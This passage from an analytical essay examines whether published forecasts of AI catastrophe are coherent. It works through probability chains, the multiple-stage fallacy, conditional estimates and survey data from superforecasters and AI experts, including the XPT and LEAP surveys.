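| AI expert 7 | 0.80% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| Non-expert 7 | 0.50% | 0.5% | 0.0 |
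| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | −0.3 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | +0.6 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.41% | 15% | +3.8 |
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | +6.6 |

Most of the superforecasters almost certainly calculated their overall estimate by multiplying their six answers, so there is no separate direct estimate to compare with the product. As with Tarsney, the two numbers match suspiciously well. Nobody has an instinctive feeling that the risk is 7.7% and not 8%, and one forecaster gave an overall figure of 0.000009%.

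For the remaining four people, the overall figure may be a separate judgment. Two of them have only a small gap between their direct estimate and the product, which could be little more than rounding. Rounding can't explain the other two gaps, because AI expert 9's direct estimate is 37 times the product and AI expert 4's is 700 times. Expert 4 gave all six premises together a 5% chance, although this person's first four answers imply only a 2.4% chance of even reaching a trillion dollars of damage.

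These two may have misread the question, though. Expert 9 gave 15% for both premise 5 and the whole chain, and Expert 4 gave 5% for both. This could be a coincidence, or they may have given the overall figure as if the earlier premises were true. A checker who finds a gap this large should ask the person what they meant before concluding that their beliefs conflict.

After excluding the person with two zeros, whose log-odds are undefined, the sixteen remaining signed gaps average +0.7, with a median of zero. Experts 4 and 9 account for almost all of that average. The average gap in Froolow's survey was larger, about +2.6, but this doesn't show that superforecasters are more coherent than readers of Astral Codex Ten, because most of the superforecasters, unlike most of Froolow's respondents, apparently didn't give a separate direct estimate.

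The individual answers also show that the published medians are a poor test of coherence. In the first round, the medians for the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%. The median direct estimate was 0.3%, a third of that, although most members' direct estimates almost exactly matched the product of their own steps. By May 2023 the difference had reversed, with 0.2% from the steps and 1% overall. Since the medians wrongly suggested incoherence in September, the later gap of +1.6 is not good evidence of incoherence either. Some of the forecasters may also have rounded a very small number up to 1%.

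### The answers about AGI

The same project also asked for forecasts that don't depend on the six premises. The forecasters' final median probability that AGI will exist was 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, their median probability was 6% that loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%. This is a minimum for catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI by 2200, because it leaves out cases where AGI arrives after 2070. If AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 also carried a 6% risk, it would add another 1.2 percentage points.

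The same project produced estimates of 0.2%, 1% and at least 2.4% for what sounds like the same danger. The third is compatible with the other two because its deadline is 2200 rather than 2070. If the risk is 1% by 2070 and at least 2.4% by 2200, at least 1.4 percentage points must come after 2070. That is plausible, given when the forecasters expected AGI. Of the 40% chance that AGI exists by 2070, 28 points fall after 2043, so most of those futures leave less than three decades for a catastrophe to happen by 2070.

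The definitions differ too. The superforecasters gave 80% to the systems in premise 1 by 2070 and only 40% to AGI by the same date. These figures are consistent if AGI is harder to build than Carlsmith's systems, which only need to beat the best humans at some important tasks, but then the two routes start from different technologies. The question about AGI also doesn't require all six premises to be true. It has no separate step for whether a loss of human power would be a catastrophe, while in the chain that step removes more than half of the remaining probability.

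The product of 0.2% is harder to reconcile with the 6%. If all of the chain's risk falls in futures with AGI by 2070, the risk in those futures is 0.2% divided by 40%, or about 0.5% by 2070, compared with 6% by 2200. More than nine-tenths of the risk would have to come after 2070 or from routes that the six premises leave out. A forecaster could believe this without contradiction, but these figures are again medians, so perhaps no single forecaster held all of these views.

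## Finding the error that made a chain too low or too high

Ben Garfinkel suspected that splitting Carlsmith's argument into six steps had made the product of his own probabilities too low, and Good Judgment warned its superforecasters that long chains can do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and thought Trump very unlikely to get through them all. Trump won the nomination the following year. Treating six stages as independent coin tosses would give a candidate a 1.6% chance.

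Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, lists three errors:

- People judge a later stage as things look today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.
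- People leave out other routes to the same end, and so treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.

Yudkowsky blamed Silver's low estimate mostly on a failure to condition on the earlier steps. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of 2015 collecting delegates the next spring, rather than one who had already won a string of primaries. This explanation is plausible because a candidate who wins the early contests has shown that the usual reasons for expecting him to fail don't apply. Still, a single surprising result can't prove that a low estimate was unreasonable.

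The product rule itself is sound. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokingly calls the belief that it is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". He thinks the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and not conditioning properly on the earlier stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own chain for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote, which Yudkowsky may have missed. He added that he saw no other route to success worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. But he conceded that it is very hard to reason as if several surprising things had already happened, so people should take such predictions less seriously.

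Kaufman still recommends the method. Businesses use it to predict how many people will get through every stage of a sale, and he thinks it works much better there than guessing the overall rate. Unlike someone forecasting an AI catastrophe, a business can count how many customers drop out at each stage. He also points out that two supposed failures, Silver's and his own, are too few to show whether multiplying stages helps or hurts in general.

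### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether it is hard or easy to keep advanced AI under control. In half of the worlds the forecaster considers possible, it is hard, and each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the other half it is easy, and each step has a 10% chance. Every step then has a 50% chance on average, and five such steps multiply to 3%. The correct answer is

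0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295,

or about 30%. The forecaster could also have reached it by multiplying, but only with the right numbers for the later steps.

| Step | Chance judged in isolation | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Correct running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

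The conditional figures rise because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard. After two steps, the forecaster should be almost 99% sure of it. Adjusting only halfway, to 66% for step 2 and about 70% for the others, gives 11% for the whole chain, which is still far too low. People can make this mistake even when every question begins with "suppose that the earlier steps have happened".

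Ignoring dependence can also make a chain too high. Suppose a serious AI accident and the later release of a much more dangerous system each have a 50% chance, but an accident would lead to regulation that cuts the chance of a release to 30%. Multiplying the two 50% figures gives a 25% chance of an accident followed by a release, but the correct figure is 15%.

### Caution about extreme probabilities

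Many people would rather say 80% than 95% because it sounds more modest. If the correct probability is 95% at each of five steps, this caution lowers the product from 77% to 33%. Caution can also make a chain too high. If the correct probability is 30% at each of four steps, but someone reluctant to go that low says 50%, the product rises from 0.8% to 6%. Both errors are about two units in log-odds. Caution therefore makes a chain too low only if most of the correct probabilities are high, so a critic who says caution made a chain too low has to argue that particular steps deserved higher numbers.

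The number of steps also affects what counts as a cautious answer. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into 24 steps, those steps must average 99.6%. Giving each step 95% sounds confident but yields only 29% for the whole event. Dividing an event into more steps leaves its probability unchanged but requires answers closer to 100%, which people are reluctant to give.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

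A product leaves out any catastrophe that skips one of the listed steps. Suppose three steps have chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 12%. If the second step fails after the first has happened, there is still a 10% chance of catastrophe by another route, and if the first step fails, there is a 5% chance. The total is

12% + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%.

The 12% was a correct answer to a narrower question, and Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his product to allow for the difference.

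Counting many routes to catastrophe can make an estimate too high, just as counting many steps can make it too low. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Someone who thinks 1% sounds overconfident and gives each route 5% gets 40%. Treating routes as independent when they share causes can also inflate the estimate. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all depend on the same breakthrough, which would open all of them at once. People who argue that disaster could come in many ways seldom write these numbers down, so this inflation is harder to spot than an error from multiplying many steps.

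### Chains that end in safety

Nate Soares, the reviewer who put the risk in Carlsmith's report above 77%, thought it more natural to treat the danger as something that could arise by many routes than as something that requires every step in a sequence. He also thought people avoid giving a premise a very high probability because it feels overconfident.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, compared the problem to a board game. Good players look for positions from which they are very likely to win, not just for ways to survive the opponent's next move. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down and safe systems help stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Lifland thought Carlsmith's wording led people to ask whether a particular system would take over, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody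 deploys a system that would.

This could matter when there are many developers. If twenty companies build powerful systems and each has a 95% chance of keeping its own harmless, the chance that all succeed is only 36%, provided their successes are independent. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it stays at 95%. Picturing one typical company can therefore overstate the chance that all twenty succeed, while multiplying the twenty probabilities without considering shared methods can understate it.

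Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is necessary, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would involve too many other factors, including deliberate misuse and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that non-AI disasters were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable.

Lifland's figures for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any catastrophe caused by AI, with or without the six premises, at 35–40%. Routes outside the premises add only five to ten points to his estimate, so most of his disagreement with Carlsmith's 5% is about the premises themselves, especially how hard it is to build harmless systems and whether a failure would grow until humanity lost power. Thinking about winning positions may have raised his estimates for those premises, but multiplying six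 premises didn't prevent him from reaching a high number.

A chain of safe outcomes can also make the risk look too high. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. This person gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that feels reasonable. Multiplying those chances implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms is very worried about AI, but he offers this as an example of bad reasoning.

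Poor conditioning can also introduce an error into the yearly chain. Suppose the annual risk is 0.01% in half of possible worlds and 1.99% in the other half. The average is 1%, as before, but the risk over the century is now 44%. Each year of survival makes it more likely that humanity lives in one of the safer worlds, so the chain should use a survival probability above 99% for later years.

### Four ways to survive

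*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) is the fullest attempt to reason from survival. It divides the ways humanity might survive into four: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau), powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people can reliably detect and disable any that would destroy it (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

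Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one in which AI merely holds political power. They calculate the risk for several imaginary people, each of whom judges every layer of safety assuming the previous ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
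|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their answers for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Someone who gives every layer between 5% and 25% ends up with a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

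The paper concludes from these calculations that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who wants to go lower must be very confident about survival. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk below 5%. But a person who gives all four layers the same chance needs only about 53% for each, which isn't extreme confidence. The case for a risk above 5% therefore depends on the paper's objections to each survival story, not on the multiplication.

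Those objections are substantial, because a ban would have to hold for thousands of years even though every country and company had a reason to break it. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, since a risk of 0.1% a year becomes 63% over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues appeal to this long horizon again when they answer critics, but most estimates of AI catastrophe stop at 2070 or 2100, so any comparison has to account for the difference.

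Although this calculation starts from survival, it multiplies the probabilities of things that must all happen before there is a catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does, so it is open to the same errors. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right has an average of 50% for each layer, the same as the moderate optimist, but their risk is halfway between 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%. If science and politics have both failed to stop dangerous AI, alignment and oversight may also be more likely to fail, and someone who gives 50% for all four layers is probably ignoring that.

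Listing survival stories does change how unlisted possibilities are counted. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, observes that most debates assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not, whereas the paper starts by assuming destruction. Carlsmith's chain counts any future that doesn't fit its six premises as safe, so leaving out a route to catastrophe makes the risk too low. The risk comes out too high if a list of survival stories is missing one, because any future that fits none of the stories counts as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues discuss some odd candidates, including divine intervention and a stalemate between rival AI systems, and suggest adding an option for other survival stories. If a moderate optimist gave that option 50% as well, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%.

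### A low chain about timing

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) that transformative AGI has about a 0.4% chance of arriving by that year. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly any human task more cheaply than people can, and they say that a superhuman but expensive system, or a cheap but uneven one, would not qualify. Such systems could still be dangerous, so the 0.4% is the wrong first step in a chain about catastrophe by 2043.

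Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps include a 60% chance of finding the necessary algorithms, a 40% chance that AI can learn fast enough, a 16% chance that running it costs less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the world produces enough chips and power. The technical and industrial steps multiply to about 1%, and a 62% chance of derailment, for instance by war or regulation, lowers this to 0.4%. They thought that a total above 10% would need unreasonably high probabilities. But how reasonable the required probabilities seem depends partly on the number of steps. The ten steps in their chain would have to average 79% to reach 10%, while five steps would have to average only 63%.

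Readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of multiplying correlated steps as if they were independent. The two agreed that the steps are "massively correlated" but said that they had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, they would have put chips and power far below 46% if they had not assumed that AI had already made great progress. This answers the charge well, at least for that step.

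Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a different objection. He called the argument "very unnecessarily conjunctive", because great success in one area can make up for weakness in another. If algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than the brain, for instance, AI will need fewer chips. Christiano compared the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. The sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but there is only a 3% chance that all five are. Even if every conditional probability is correct, multiplying them leaves out the cases in which a strong result compensates for a weak one.

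Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making this mistake and again pointed to their conditional probabilities. Christiano withdrew part of the criticism after finding that their estimate of running costs allowed for AI much more efficient than the brain. Making such allowances is the right way to handle the problem, but they have to cover every step that a success elsewhere could make easier. Christiano suggested, for example, that AI could first automate research and then use the results to automate physical work. In that case, slow progress in teaching AI physical skills would matter much less than the chain implies.

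He also suspected that they had counted some difficulties twice. Their reply strengthens that suspicion, because it says the 60% refers to algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". That condition already removes part of the uncertainty about learning speed and running costs, so the 40% and 16% should be higher than they would be for algorithms without it.

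One reader objected that if all the technical steps happen by 2043, they will probably happen just before it, which leaves little time for a derailment such as a war or a ban. The reply was that derailments come earlier and prevent the technical steps. If so, the technical probabilities must assume that no derailment occurs, and the 62% must be the chance of derailment before anyone knows how the technology turns out. The multiplication is then valid, but if the technical figures already include some delay from wars or regulation, applying the 62% counts that delay twice.

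### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The blogger puts the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%, after accounting for five ways humanity could avoid that outcome.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Remaining risk |
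|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

In the review, Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and accepts that people can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages. But the blogger says each probability in the review is conditional on the other ways of avoiding catastrophe having failed. Silver's stages were different, in this view, because a candidate who had passed the first three would very likely pass the rest. The blogger adds that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities of all the claims an argument needs.

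Harms replies that claiming to have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean the blogger has done so. His best evidence is the third stage, which assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. The blogger's reasons for optimism there include using reinforcement learning to direct the AI's drives, but that is part of ordinary training, so the same reason lowers the risk twice. If better methods had only a 30% chance of working once ordinary training had failed, the final risk would be 6%, with every other number unchanged.

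The scope of the second stage is disputed. The blogger uses the term "RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Harms's essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, criticised this technique in particular. A commenter objected that the blogger meant current alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded that he had probably read the term too narrowly. The broader reading makes the 70% for the second stage easier to defend but the 70% for the third harder, because if all current methods have failed, fewer methods remain that could succeed.

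Harms then applies the blogger's method to the fourth stage. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, not 60%. The list is a useful reminder of what the stage requires, but the 33% is no more reliable than any other product of round numbers. Some steps also make later ones easier, since an AI that frightens people enough to unite them makes a lasting ban more likely.

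Small changes like these still have a large effect on the estimated risk. With 30% for better methods and 33% for a shutdown, the risk is 10%, about four times the original figure.

Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using obedient AI as a weapon, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate figure of about 8%, so omitting the first route isn't an error in the 2.6%.

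One commenter defended the blogger's side by arguing that if catastrophe requires many things to happen, safety requires only that one of them fails to happen, so catastrophe and safety cannot both be improbable. This is correct, but it doesn't settle which one is improbable. That depends on whether the ways to avoid catastrophe are distinct or are the same one described differently.

Harms would replace the five stages with two questions, whether humanity will build superintelligence and whether things will turn out fine if it does. The blogger's numbers imply a 97% chance that they will, since the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.9%. Someone who would have said 97% when asked directly can keep the chain, but someone who would have said 80% has to explain what they learned from answering the five questions separately, or change some of the answers.

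### Questions to put to any chain

- Could the final event happen even if one of the steps failed? If so, the product is a minimum, and the author should estimate how much the other routes add.
- What would each step reveal about the ones after it? A forecaster can name two or three different worlds, work out the whole chain in each, and average the results. If the answer is very different from the original product, the original numbers probably ignored what the steps have in common.
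- Does the same reason support more than one number? It helps to write the reasons beside each step and cross out any that an earlier step has already used up or ruled out.
- How high would the steps have to be to match the direct estimate? For a direct estimate of 15% and six steps, the average must be 73%. The forecaster can then look for particular steps that deserve to go up, or decide that the direct estimate was too high.
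- Would the forecaster give the same answer if neighbouring steps were a single question? Two steps at 50% commit a person to 25% for the pair, and many people will find that they don't believe it.
- If nobody has thought of a particular future, does the calculation treat it as safe or as a catastrophe? Changing this default and adding an explicit "something else" shows how much of the result comes from the list being incomplete.

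## Comparing unconditional estimates with the same forecaster's conditional ones

A forecaster doesn't need a six-step chain to be inconsistent. Three numbers are enough: the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that AGI arrives by some date, and the chance of a catastrophe if it does. With C for the catastrophe and A for AGI by that date, the law of total probability gives

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A).

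The last product can't be negative, so the overall estimate has a minimum:

P(C) ≥ P(C|A) × P(A).

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance if it does, can't coherently put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 below 10%.

Many forecasters never say how likely they think AGI is. Dividing such a forecaster's overall estimate by their estimate conditional on AGI gives the highest chance of AGI that fits both. An overall risk of 2% and a conditional risk of 20% are coherent only if the forecaster gives AGI at most a 10% chance of arriving by the date in question. If the same forecaster has said elsewhere that AGI will probably arrive by then, the estimates conflict.

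With all three numbers, a checker can also work out what the forecaster must believe about a future without AGI:

P(C|not A) = (P(C) − P(C|A) × P(A)) / P(not A).

If the implied risk without AGI is negative, the forecaster's estimates contradict each other, but even a positive result can be hard to believe. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 9%, the risk given AGI at 10% and the probability of AGI at 50%. The risk without AGI must then be 8%. These estimates are coherent, but they imply that AGI makes almost no difference to the risk, which is an odd position for a forecaster who argues that AGI is dangerous.

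The overall estimate must also lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones, provided that the scenarios cover every possibility. This check is more reliable for published medians than the minimum calculated by multiplying a scenario's probability by the risk in that scenario. If everyone on a coherent panel thinks rapid progress is the riskiest scenario, the panel's overall median can't exceed its median for rapid progress. But the overall median can fall below the minimum calculated from the panel's medians, because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

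### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT's conditional questions about extinction caused by AI came only in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. In the original tournament, forecasters worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. For the long-range questions, the organisers rewarded them for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The follow-up survey had no team discussion and no rewards for accuracy.

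The follow-up also asked how likely AGI was by 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives those answers, and Hadshar's companion post on AI risk gives the extinction estimates. Together they contain all three numbers needed for the test.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
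| Highest coherent chance of AGI by 2070 | 22.5% | 33% |
| Chance they gave to AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Implied risk by 2100 without AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

(The overall estimates are for people who also took the follow-up. The medians for everyone in the tournament were 0.38% and 3%.)

Both groups' estimates pass this test. The implied risks without AGI by 2070 are also reasonable, since AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100. The groups differ more on when the danger comes. Assuming AGI by 2070, extending the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 raises the superforecasters' median from 1% to 3%, but the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Superforecasters apparently think most of the risk comes more than thirty years after AGI, while experts apparently think most of it comes sooner.

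### Which AGI the forecasters meant

The answers pass the coherence test only with the right definition of AGI. The follow-up defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much. Tournament participants had earlier answered two questions about less demanding or vaguer milestones. One was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The other was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

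The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046, so both groups gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2070. The experts gave 46% by 2050, so their figure for 2070 must be at least that high. Multiplying each group's probabilities by its conditional estimate, 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts, gives a minimum for the overall risk.

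| Event by 2070 | Minimum risk, superforecasters | Minimum risk, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as the follow-up defined it | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 0.42% | 2.8% |
| Advanced AI passes the four tests | 0.5% | 3% |
| *Overall risk they actually gave* | *0.225%* | *2%* |

Neither of the middle rows shows that the two groups contradicted themselves. With advanced AI as the condition, the superforecasters' signed gap would be −0.8 or lower, which means that their overall estimate was less than half of what their other answers required. But the 1% and 6% assume AI that can replace human workers. A system that passes a Turing test and plays an Atari game could be much less dangerous, and nobody asked the forecasters for the risk in that case. The same caution applies to Good Judgment's superforecasters, whose 40% for AGI by 2070 also exceeds the 22.5% limit. The samples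 also differ, since only about thirty superforecasters and five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, compared with 78 and 23 in the follow-up.

Differences in definition don't explain all the inconsistencies. Participants in the follow-up also said whether they agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed, but only about 26% had given AGI by 2070 a chance of at least 50%. The figures for experts of all kinds were 61% and 36%. The two extra years can't account for much of the difference. People may have agreed because AGI seemed plausible, without thinking it more likely than not.

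Another pair of questions leaves less room for interpretation. The follow-up asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. Such growth must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070, but the median estimate for 2100 was lower.

| Output more than 15% above the previous record | By 2070, described as transformative AI | By 2100, described as growth |
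|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |

If the same people answered both questions, as the matching sample sizes suggest, the medians prove that at least some of them were incoherent. The superforecasters' difference is small enough to be due to rounding, but the AI experts' estimate fell by two-thirds when the deadline moved thirty years later. The experts probably responded to the phrase "transformative AI" rather than to the growth rate in its definition.

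This weakens any test that uses their answers about transformative AI. The AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a 2% chance overall and a 3% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2070. Those estimates are coherent as long as the chance of transformative AI by 2070 is at most 67%. The experts put that chance at 15%, far below the limit, but it isn't clear whether their 15% and 3% refer to the economic event in the definition or to whatever they took the name to mean.

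### Why a conflict could be false

Even with AGI defined the same way throughout, the XPT's overall and conditional questions don't match exactly. In the tournament, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. In the follow-up, they assumed AGI by 2070 and estimated the chance of "human extinction", with no cause named.

The conditional answer could therefore include nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, which would make the test too strict. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of a superforecaster's 1% conditional estimate come from causes other than AI. The risk from AI if AGI arrives is then 0.6%, and the highest coherent chance of AGI by 2070 rises from 22.5% to 37.5%. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance by that date would look incoherent on the published numbers without having made a mistake.

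The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, so their answers, read literally, imply that the arrival of AGI would not change the total risk. That would be a strange view, and many of them probably assumed that the question about extinction after AGI meant extinction caused by AI. But a checker can't tell who read it that way, and the two readings require different tests.

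The conditional estimates were also collected later than the unconditional ones. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while the follow-up was under way. A superforecaster might have put the overall risk at 0.2% in October but at 0.5% by January, when they gave AGI by 2070 a 30% chance and extinction a 1% chance if it arrived. Those January answers imply an overall risk of at least 0.3%, which conflicts with the October estimate even though it is consistent with what the forecaster believed in January.

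The XPT therefore provides no good evidence that its members' conditional estimates of extinction contradict their overall ones, but its questions weren't designed to find such contradictions. In a better design, members would have given both estimates on the same day, both for extinction *caused by AI*, and would also have given an estimate for a future without AGI.

### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP survey

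The ninth wave of LEAP avoided the problem of the missing cause. Panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI under two different assumptions about progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

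| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve up to 2030 but only by five up to 2100. This makes sense, because if progress is slow until 2030, it still has another seventy years to catch up.

The institute's summary of the wave gives no overall estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to compare with these, and no figure for the moderate scenario that earlier waves of LEAP placed between the other two. But if every expert thinks that the risk grows with the speed of progress, a median overall estimate for 2100 outside the range between the conditional medians, 2% to 10%, would show that at least some of them were incoherent.

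A narrower range requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, appears to provide them. The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If *m* is the risk with moderate progress, the overall risk is

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × *m* + 0.23 × 10% = 2.9% + 0.49*m*.

Since *m* should be between 2% and 10%, the result is between 3.8% and 7.8%. But this calculation treats the 28% and 23% as probabilities, although respondents were not asked for probabilities in the question that produced them.

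### What the scenario weights mean

LEAP asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for progress by then. The first report nonetheless described the average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate has an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

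The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that people had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%, although their probability of rapid progress is still 23%.

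If 90% and 20% are instead the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid" in each case, the expected share is also 36%, but the best answer still depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving the expected share, so this person should say 36%. Under a rule based on absolute error, which rewards giving the median, the same person should say 20%. titotal doubted that anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

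The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question this way because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast of it, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, added that the method helps with stubborn panellists, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what their colleagues will say. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are valuable, but replied that answers to this one mix a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel chooses at random.

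The critics were right on this narrow point, and the institute changed its wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One author still defended treating the results as probabilities that each scenario will be the best match. This reading is valid if panellists expect the whole panel to agree on the correct answer, because the expected share then equals the probability, but few people can expect several hundred experts to do so.

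For the total-probability test, this matters less than one might expect. A predicted share *s* implies a probability of

(*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*),

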